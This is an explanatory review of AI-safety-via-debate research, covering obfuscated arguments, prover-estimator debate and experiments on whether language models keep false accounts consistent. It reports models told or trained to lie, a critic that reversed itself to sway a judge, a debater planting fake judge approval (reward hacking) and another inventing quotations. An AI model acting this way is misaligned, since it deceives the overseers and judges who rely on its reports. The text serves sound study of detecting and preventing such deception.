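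The method needs a small lie and an accurate formula. A poor estimate adds its own errors, which make the last range more likely to be wrong. Near the end both debaters can count exactly, so the honest debater will catch any remaining excess.

This liar states only 20 counts after the total and ignores the other small ranges. If it always uses the same formula and the same way of rounding, its answers are also fixed across branches, because each range in the tree has only one chain of larger ranges above it. It doesn't need a complete false world or any knowledge of where the flaw in its story is. Not knowing helps it, because its opponent has the same formula and knows no more than it does.

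### Why limited debaters can establish less

The PSPACE and NEXP proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the flaw in any of these arguments. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AI systems, though limited, could use shortcuts to work through enormous arguments and explain just the parts that a judge needed to see. They came to think this was too optimistic.

Suppose each debater can carry out a billion steps of computation. If the argument has fewer steps than that, a debater can write it all out and its opponent can check every line. If the argument is much longer, the opponent may be silent only because it hasn't found the mistake. The judge can then trust only what the debaters could have written out and checked. This is why the guarantee for limited debaters covers only MA, the class of problems with short, quickly checked proofs.

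One of the researchers told a reader that having both debaters write out their arguments at the start is close to how they imagined running debate in practice. The researcher added that this covers only arguments short enough to write down.

That excludes a lot of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence often rests on concepts they trust from long experience. An experienced physicist may correctly sense that an approach to a problem will get messy, but have no argument to give the judge.

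### Questions with secret answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how much computing time this takes. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, one side writes out the 1,000 steps, the other picks one, and only that one is explained in full, for a total of about 2,000. But this works only if the opponent picks the right step. If the liar fills its argument with claims that neither debater can settle and gets one of them wrong, the opponent has to expand all 1,000.

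The post proposes that the opponent show the liar can't answer this type of question at all. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the liar, which hasn't seen the debate, about the product's factors. If the copy claims there are no factors in a range that contains one of those primes, the opponent can reveal the prime. Unlike cross-examination, which tests whether the liar repeats itself, this tests whether the liar knows what it claims to know.

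The opponent must be able to make up problems with hidden answers, and the liar must be unable to tell the made-up problems from real ones. Whether this is possible depends on the problem. If the task is to find a text with a given hash, the opponent can choose a text and then compute its hash. But if the task is to find an input that meets a fixed target when hashed with a random string, as in Bitcoin mining, nobody can start from the answer and work back.

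A reader objected that the fresh copy could just say "I don't know". The reply conceded that this answer would count against the liar only if the judge knew the two problems were equally hard, and that nobody had a useful way to formalise that similarity. The reply also announced a different protocol with better properties.

### Let the opponent state its uncertainty

That protocol is prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and argues for it. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true. Each round then goes as follows:

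1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim whose probability she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

Alice scores by finding inconsistencies in Bob's estimates. Each round checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave for the claim above them. Alice gains points if they differ in the direction she predicted and loses points otherwise, unless she said his estimate was right, in which case she scores zero. In the last round, the judge assesses the remaining claim directly and compares the verdict with Bob's probability. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

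The stakes more than double in each round. If they triple from 3 to 9, 27 and 81, for example, a gain in the last round outweighs losses in all three earlier ones. This protects an honest Alice from a lying Bob. Suppose her claim is true but Bob gives it a 10% chance. He can keep that estimate consistent by also giving false probabilities to her subclaims. Alice follows the largest error down the tree of subclaims until Bob gives honest probabilities that don't fit his previous estimate, or until the debate reaches the judge. In either case, she wins more than she lost in the earlier rounds.

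If Alice is the liar, Bob can defend himself by admitting what he doesn't know. Suppose she supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the first subclaim a 9/10 chance of being true, the second 8/9 if the first is true, the third 7/8 if the first two are true, and so on, down to zero for the tenth if the other nine are true. These probabilities multiply to zero, which fits his view that the main claim is false.

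Without these conditions, his ten separate estimates of 90% would have multiplied to about 35%, contradicting his estimate for the main claim. Barnes and Christiano had met the same problem with linked answers in their own debates, and had also let debaters make one answer depend on another.

Alice can't gain from Bob's estimates either. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten. But her reward depends on the size of the error, so she gains 0.1 when she is right and loses 0.9 when she is wrong, which averages to zero. Her only other reward is a small one at the start, which she gets if her answer matches a coin flip weighted by Bob's estimate. If his estimate is accurate, she gets it by telling the truth.

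Bob has to give all his probabilities in a round before he learns which branch Alice will open, so he can't adapt them to her choice. Alice picks the branch after seeing Bob's numbers, and she can decide how to split the next claim when she gets there. She never has to say how she would have defended the branches she leaves closed. Only the details of her supposed proof, given at the end, must come from a copy of her that hasn't seen the debate, so she can't adapt those. But adapting her argument helps a lying Alice only if she can tell in which direction Bob is wrong.

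### What the theorem promises

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that requires comparable computing power and keeps her reward close to zero when she lies. The proof only requires Bob's estimates to be good enough that Alice, with her limited abilities, can't tell them from the truth.

Alice therefore answers truthfully on most questions once training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player chooses a strategy first and the other responds to it. Her share of correct answers is above 1 − 4ε, where ε is the size of the errors in probability that her arguments must tolerate. With ε = 0.01, she is right on more than 96% of questions.

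Bob may need much more computing power than "comparable" suggests. The bound on his computation contains the factor q × 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is already about 10 million for ten subclaims, and the bound grows further with the precision he needs. The proof also builds his strategy through a learning procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on questions whose answers are unknown. The theorem therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it.

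An honest Alice can count on winning only if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim she uses and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause even smaller errors in the probability of the main claim. Without stability, a lying Bob could spread one large error over many subclaims, each off by too little to hurt him much.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is unstable because small errors in them add up. If Bob lowers the probability of each subclaim from 100% to 99%, the main claim falls to about 90%. If the main claim needs only a majority of 11 independent subclaims, the same errors leave it almost certain. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each judgement. But the judge then has to know that the evidence is independent, and asking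 more questions about each piece doesn't establish that.

The logic tree is unstable because every claim in it depends on both of its subclaims. The halving debate over a long computation is also unstable, because the final state is right only if both halves of the run are right. Prover-estimator debate therefore does not guarantee that an honest debater will win with the kind of argument used to introduce recursive debate.

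If an argument is unstable, a lying Alice still gets little reward, but an honest Alice may get little too. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* depends on this distinction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one requires a debate protocol without obfuscated arguments. It relied on prover-estimator debate, which was not yet public, to meet that requirement, and it listed stability as a caveat. If the stability assumption failed, a developer could notice because Alice's average reward in training would stay below a known threshold. But the developer would then have no trained system whose answers the safety case would cover.

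### Objections from readers

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to tell those arguments from equally long honest ones. Stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed with her assessment.

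Another reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theorem assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He added that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts, or at least what she sees. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects there to be arguments that she can navigate but Bob can't defend against. A designer who uses an older, more trusted model as a new model's opponent would therefore lose the theorem's guarantee.

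Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. Suppose people always rate claims that sound negative as unlikely. Alice writes the subclaims and picks the branch, so she can steer Bob to places where the judge's probabilities are inconsistent. Bob then loses either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. He noted that it could corrupt the answer even if people judged every branch of the tree, and that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias.

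### Reject arguments that depend on too much

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, address two weaknesses of the theorem. Prover-estimator debate works on average over many questions, so it may fail on a particular one, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways. In their protocol, which covers the same class of problems, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

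Alice again splits her claim, and this time she says which subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim for the next round.

In their example, a claim holds if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of hitting a lie, even if he doesn't know which ones they are. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one lie would be enough to change the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects to the argument instead.

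The protocol measures this fragility with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob's chance of picking a lie in each round is at least 1/ρ, and ρ is 4 in the example with 66 papers. His chance of picking a lie in all five rounds is therefore at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would very probably be enough to catch Alice. The full tree, with 99 subclaims at every split, would have about 9.5 billion leaves.

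When a claim needs all of its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims and the advantage disappears. In the logic tree ρ is 2 at every split, so after 20 levels Bob has a chance of one in 1,048,576, which is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this without knowing more about human judgement. If the best way to split a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d human judgements. The proof treats people as a black box that answers one question at a time, with no known connection between the answers. All earlier theory on debate made the same assumption. A protocol that handles fragile arguments would have to use some structure in how people judge.

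Li and colleagues consider it natural to reject fragile arguments when each step rests on fuzzy human judgement. That seems right for a literature review, but it is harder to accept for a contract that one clause can ruin or a program that one line can break, because the honest argument in those cases is fragile too.

### How to test for hidden flaws

These theorems don't show how often a liar can hide a flaw from its opponent in practice. Barnes now finds it plausible that her recipe fails for many claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments could have built more stable arguments from independent evidence. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* made a similar point about a model that has learned to translate a language just by reading it. The model may not be able to justify its translation in a way people could follow, but a false translation might still contradict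 itself fairly quickly.

A designer can test whether the flaw can be found by having a model write a complete false argument about a question with a known answer, then allowing no changes to it. A copy of the model, given the right answer, then estimates how likely each branch is to contain the flaw. If its estimates are no better than chance, holding the liar to its answers will not help the honest side. The designer should run the same test on long honest arguments, because if an opponent raises the same vague doubts about both kinds, the judge can't use those doubts to tell them apart.

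Repeating the test with a larger computing budget for the opponent also helps. One reply in the 2024 discussion distinguished flaws that more effort would uncover, which seem common, from cases like factoring, where extra effort yields almost nothing until the answer suddenly appears. If the verdict flips when the opponent gets more time, the flaw was of the first kind.

The arguments need to be large enough to hide a flaw. Irving thinks most experiments since 2018 have been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, and he wants datasets built to provoke it. Barnes recommends asking whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with a debate get the right answer almost every time. Measuring a small average gain over a baseline instead takes many cheap, shallow debates, and their short arguments leave a liar few places to hide a mistake.

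## Measure whether a language model can keep a false account consistent under questioning

Holding a liar to its answers costs it little if it can easily keep its story straight. Researchers have tested how well language models do this outside debate, by telling or training them to say false things and then questioning them. Their studies often use the word "consistency" for three different abilities. Suppose a model falsely says that a museum closed in 1998:

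- *Remembering the lie* means saying 1998 again later in the same conversation, where the model can reread its first answer.
- *Repeating the lie in separate conversations* means that two copies of the model both say 1998, though neither has seen the other's answer.
- *Working out the consequences* means denying that the museum held an exhibition in 2001, though nobody has mentioned 2001 before.

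A liar needs only the first ability to stay consistent on the path. It needs the second to keep its account the same across branches, and the third to pass checks on claims it hasn't prepared.

### Remembering a lie in one conversation

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told five models to deceive the user and keep doing so. They used 600 trivia, translation and maths questions, and counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model got the question right without the instruction. After each lie, the model did an unrelated task and then answered a follow-up question.

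OpenAI's o1 lied in 71% of its first answers when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It lied again in 91% of the follow-ups, and 75% of those second lies were consistent with the first, so about 69% of its first lies led to a consistent second one. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro lied more often at first, in 80% to 99% of answers, but lied again in only 7% to 8% of the follow-ups. About half of those second lies were consistent with the first, so 3% to 5% of their first lies led to a consistent second one.

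These models date from 2024, so the low scores don't show what current models can do. The scores also mix the ability to repeat a lie with the ability to reason from it. The trivia follow-ups only reworded the first question, but those in maths and translation built on the model's false answer.

Guessing games test memory without requiring a false belief. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model picks a secret word from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. It loses as soon as no word on the list fits all its answers. This rule checks only the answers the model has given, so the model can switch unnoticed to another word that fits them.

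### Giving the same answer in separate conversations

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would switch its secretly chosen number during questioning. The model saw ten numbers, secretly chose one and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen, so these side questions never appeared in the main conversation.

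GPT-4o's copies changed their answer in 43% of turns, and at least once in every game. Yet a second model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in what GPT-4o said in the main conversation. DeepSeek-v3.1 contradicted itself openly in 81% of games. When it reasoned before answering, that share fell to 29%, but the share of turns in which its copies changed their answer rose from 38% to 54%.

Training also affected the two abilities differently. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its side answers close to the first one. This cut changes in the side answers from 37% of turns to 14%, but the judge still found open contradictions in every game. Another training method cut open contradictions to 14% of games but left changes in the side answers at 32% of turns. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 20 games per condition, so small differences mean little.

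*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that GPT-4o had made no earlier choice, so its shifting answers were not changes of mind. Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, so no run could hold a choice that the others lacked, and the later answers were spread across the ten options. When the text stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift almost disappeared.

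A debate designer faces much the same problem on either reading. A model that used a word without fixing its meaning will answer later questions from the text in its context, which may include the opponent's attack. It can therefore produce an adaptive lie without having planned one.

A model can use private notes to fix its answer in advance. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret word in Hangman or, in a second task, play a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, they split the conversation into copies. The model revealed the secret in one copy and, in each of the others, said whether a particular candidate was the secret. The researchers chose five candidates, including the revealed secret, to fit everything said so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the other four.

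The table shows pass rates over 50 runs, first for models given only the public conversation and then for models that also rewrote a short private note every turn.

| Model | Hangman, no notes | Hangman, notes | Patient, no notes | Patient, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

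Without notes, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied every candidate, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman, and Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the illness during the conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model without private memory cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible and that its answers fit its own secret. Their proof takes two secrets that fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next question. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it can't give the right answer in both. This rules out reliably keeping a secret that varies from game to game and is recorded nowhere, but a model that picks the same word every time could still succeed, since a fixed rule could produce all its answers. A debater lying about one particular fact may have this easier task,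 because the question itself may lead every copy of the debater to the same lie.

A designer who uses frozen copies of the debater has to decide whether the copies keep its private notes. If they do, a liar can use notes written before the attack to keep its answers consistent. The opponent will then find fewer contradictions between copies, but it will have one fixed false claim to attack.

Models that developers have trained to give false answers also give different answers in different conversations. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and sampled ten answers to each. The models often gave false answers but occasionally told the truth, so repeating a question sometimes drew out the truth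 after a false answer. The researchers selected questions that drew inaccurate answers, and preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers to ones the models constantly refused, so the results don't show how often censored models tell the truth in general.

### Working out what else would be true

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether it used them in related tasks. One false fact put the usual temperature for baking a cake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget.

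The researchers compared three ways of giving a model a false fact. They used a persuasive prompt, edited the parts of the model that store the fact, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true. The edited models rarely applied the fact to other subjects. The prompted and document-trained models usually did, except with facts that contradict basic science or history.

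Prompted and document-trained models behaved differently when a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it.

The prompted model, which abandoned the false fact, is closer to a dishonest debater because it still knows the truth, whereas a document-trained model that believes the false fact isn't lying. The researchers also wrote the training documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences, so the document-trained model didn't have to work out the whole account itself. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a false account widely, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model could invent one alone.

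Even trained models could give incompatible answers to different kinds of question. One model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the false law, the model correctly identified the law as false. An opponent with access to separate copies of the model could quote both answers.

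Training a new model for every lie takes a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They measured the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training, this share rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

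The belief was weaker when a user pushed back. In Sutradhar and Roger's test, the user first asked whether the fact was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Their model kept affirming the fact more often than an ordinary prompted model, but less often than models trained on documents about that one fact. If the result carries over to debate, a liar could learn a general skill of treating an assigned claim as true, but might still abandon the claim under repeated challenge.

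### Detecting lies with further questions

Work before 2025 suggested that a few extra questions could expose a lying model. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes methods in which a second model questions the first, or researchers ask logically equivalent questions and look for different answers. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a model yes-or-no questions unrelated to its suspected lie and trained a simple classifier on how likely it was to say yes or no.

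In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this classifier and three other detectors on harder cases. Two of the others read the model's internal activity, and the third was a judge model that read its written reasoning. They first prompted 31 models to lie about trivia the models knew. Half of these prompts also told the model to maintain the lie when challenged. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief and deny it when asked.

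Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars. The judge, which did read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because they had checked each model's hidden belief by reading the same kind of reasoning. In a debate, a liar whose reasoning was hidden or did not mention the lie would be harder to catch.

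One of their trained liars shows why indirect questions can help. It believed the user was female, and it used feminine endings when the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Cooney and colleagues trained it to do both, so the example shows what an opponent could look for but not how often liars reveal what they are hiding in this way.

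Asking a model whether it lied has had mixed results. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes adding a question about whether the answer was truthful, with the reply "Yes" already filled in, before a detector read the model's internal activity. The question made little difference when the detector had trained on the same kind of task. On other datasets, it improved detection for Llama models on two out of three but worsened it for Qwen models.

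Casademunt and colleagues had more success when they asked the censored models to judge their own answers. The models spotted their false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did. They had learned to give false answers on certain subjects but apparently not to defend those answers when asked to classify them, though a debater trained to win might learn to do both.

### A test for adaptive answers

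None of these studies compares a liar's answers under two different attacks. A designer can make this comparison by saving a model just after it makes a claim, then giving copies different continuations of the debate and questioning each one.

1. Choose a false claim and a true claim of the same form. Check that the model knows the truth by asking a neutral question in ten fresh conversations, and keep the pair only if all ten answers are right. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a similar filter, which keeps a question only if the model picks the same answer ten times out of ten.
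2. Tell the model to defend the false claim in a short opening statement, then save it.
3. Write two continuations in which the opponent attacks different parts of the statement. Neither should contain the answer to any test question.
4. Write about ten short questions. Some should ask what a word in the statement meant, some should repeat an earlier question in new words, and some should ask about consequences. Keep them easy. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that most models score higher on a measure of deceptive intention as questions get harder, but Shkolnikov objects that such errors may just reflect limited ability.
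5. Put each question to 20 copies that have seen only the opening statement, 20 that have also seen the first attack and 20 that have seen the second. Ask each copy only one question, so that it can't match its answer to an earlier one.
6. For each question, count how often the answers differ between the two attacks. Separately, count pairs of answers to different questions that can't both be true.
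7. Have another set of copies answer all the questions in one conversation. If there are fewer contradictions there, the model was probably relying on its earlier answers to stay consistent.
8. Repeat everything with the true claim. This control is needed because a model may also abandon true answers under challenge, which is what *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) sets out to measure.

Copies can disagree by chance even when they have seen the same text, so the count in step 6 needs a correction. For a yes-or-no question, let a be the share of "yes" answers after the first attack and b the share after the second. Two copies that have both seen the first attack disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two that have both seen the second disagree with probability 2b(1 − b). A copy from each group disagrees with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

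(a − b)².

This is the extra disagreement that comes from the difference between the attacks.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A model defends the false total from the earlier prime example, 5 primes up to 10. The opponent attacks either the count between 5 and 10 or the overlap between the ranges. Separate copies of the model then answer whether "between 5 and 10" included 5. In the control, the model defends the true total of 4, made up of "3 up to 5" and "1 between 5 and 10", against the same two attacks.

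| Claim | "Yes" with no attack | "Yes" after attack on the count | "Yes" after attack on the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, 5 primes | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| True, 4 primes | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

For the false claim, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. Copies given the same attack disagree 25% of the time on average, and copies given different attacks disagree 74% of the time. The difference is 49 percentage points, which equals (a − b)². For the true claim, the difference is only 0.25 points. With 20 copies per group, chance could produce a difference of about 2.5 points if "yes" and "no" were equally likely, so only the false claim shows a clear effect.

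Suppose that another 20 copies, which have seen no attack, all say that "up to 5" included 5. Pairing their answers with those in the first column gives the second count in step 6. For the false claim, 60% of pairs put 5 in both ranges and the other 40% make the second count wrong, so every pair reveals a fault. For the true claim, 10% of pairs also put 5 in both ranges, because the honest debater slipped.

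### How to read the result

In the invented example, the model's answer changes with the attack, each time toward the meaning that protects the part under attack. The model therefore gains from being free to adapt its answers across branches. The copies that saw no attack split 12 to 8, so the model hadn't settled on a meaning when it made the claim. An opponent could expose this by questioning a frozen copy several times.

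The test wouldn't show that the model planned to adapt, because the attack might just have made one meaning more prominent. A third continuation of the same length, about an unrelated subject, would show whether extra text alone shifts the answers. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns. A model told to defend a claim might come to accept it, and the neutral questions in step 1 wouldn't reveal this. An opponent could still use the contradictions, but calling them lies would need separate evidence.

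A score near zero could mean that the model follows a fixed rule, or that neither attack gave it a reason to change its answer. With 20 copies per group, the test could also miss a real difference, because the shares of "yes" answers could differ by up to about 30 percentage points by chance. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes roughly 200 copies per group. Even if a model never adapts, the argument it defends may have a flaw that no opponent can find.

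A low score for a model that has only been told to lie doesn't show how it would behave after training to win debates. Training could make its lies more fixed if judges punish contradictions between copies, or more adaptive if judges see only one branch.

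## Check whether trained debaters are punished for contradicting themselves

Training changes a debater only through its reward. If a debater contradicts itself and the judge still sides with it, it will learn to contradict itself more often, even if an opponent could easily have exposed the contradiction. Researchers published such a case in July 2026. Both contradictory statements were in the debate itself, so nobody needed a frozen copy to find the contradiction.

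### A critic that reversed itself

The team trained an open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to play two roles on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. A proposer solves a problem, a critic comments on the solution, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether the solution is valid. In the two-turn version, the judge decides after one critique. The four-turn version adds a reply from the proposer and a final comment from the critic. The team based rewards only on the judge's verdict and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

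In the four-turn version, the critic learned to say at first that the proposal appeared correct, then to condemn it in its last turn. Its early approval gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and its attack came when the proposer could no longer answer. The critic failed to meet even the weakest of the three grades of consistency, consistency on the path, but its harsh language still swayed the judge.

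With the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, rejections of correct proposals rose more slowly and by less.

The proposals still became more accurate on held-out problems in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions did better than a proposer trained without a critic and worse than one trained on the correct answers. With the stronger judge, the runs were too close to tell apart.

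Proposals can improve even when the judge rejects most of them, because the training method compares attempts with each other. The team ran eight debates for each problem and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose an accepted proposal earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, the average is 0.125, so the accepted proposal is 0.875 above average and training strongly reinforces it. If the judge rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the proposer learns nothing from that problem.

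The team regards these results as early evidence rather than proof. It used only one random seed, put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the no-critic comparison, and lacked some important controls, such as a critic that does not learn. It blames the reversal on rules that reward the critic for every rejection, even of a correct proposal, and let the critic speak last. Possible fixes are to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and to have both sides write their closing statements at the same time. The team does not know whether these fixes would end the problem or only lead to subtler tricks.

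A penalty for contradictions also has to be separate from the verdict. A critic may contradict itself about a proposal that is wrong. If the judge punishes the critic by accepting the proposal, the proposer is rewarded for a wrong answer. A designer can avoid this by subtracting the penalty from the critic's score without adding it to the proposer's.

### A critic that may lie

Google DeepMind got a better result with a stronger model and much shorter critiques. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without doing the task better. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. As Alice, the model writes a solution, and as Bob, it criticises that solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5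 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only Alice's solution and at 74.7% when it also saw Bob's critique. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critique made a bigger difference after the peak, when it kept accuracy near that level. Without it, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, because she learned to add remarks approving her own work, written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training.

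Critique length may explain why debate protected this judge but misled the one in the July experiment. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in those runs, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The July critic could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn, several times Bob's limit. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the July model could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas theirs still had much room to improve.

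Telling Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt instructed him to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved just as he did when prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. A debater told not to contradict itself would probably also stop following that instruction if contradictions won votes.

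Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Cross-examination relies on quoting a frozen copy's answers to the judge. A debater could forge these quotations too, so the system should insert them itself.

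When Alice could reply to Bob, her accuracy under the weakened judge rose almost to its level under the normal judge without a reply, although she too started using capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, letting her reply did not help.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. Once training ends, they keep only Alice's first answer, so they want Bob to attack it as hard as he can, whether or not it is correct. This design gives the judge no reason to punish Bob's contradictions for their own sake. It can still produce good answers if correct solutions survive his attacks more often than wrong ones.

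### Judges who repeat the critic

A judge can punish a contradiction only by comparing what a debater said with something else. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked at whether judges do this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, though they did no training. In their debates, a proposer answers a programming question or a grid puzzle, and a critic reads the answer and decides whether to agree. Neither may change sides afterwards, so the July critic's reversal would break the rules.

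They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer, for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

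In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges did less of their own checking once a critic joined. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said.

Even judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, reports the judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it labels correctly. For the stronger Qwen pair, recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap may exist because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges are probably just accepting what the critic says, despite instructions to check both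 sides. Such a judge would be unlikely to penalize the critic for contradicting itself.

Later turns, where a debater is most likely to contradict itself, hardly affected the verdicts. For the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a similar result. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but the judge did almost as well when neither side could see the other's arguments. Either the debaters rarely refuted each other, or the judge gained little from the refutations.

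One reader objected that Elasky and colleagues had tested a grading aid rather than adversarial debate, since their critic is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their setup was not adversarial. Their results therefore show how judges treat a critic's claims, but not what a critic trained to win would do.

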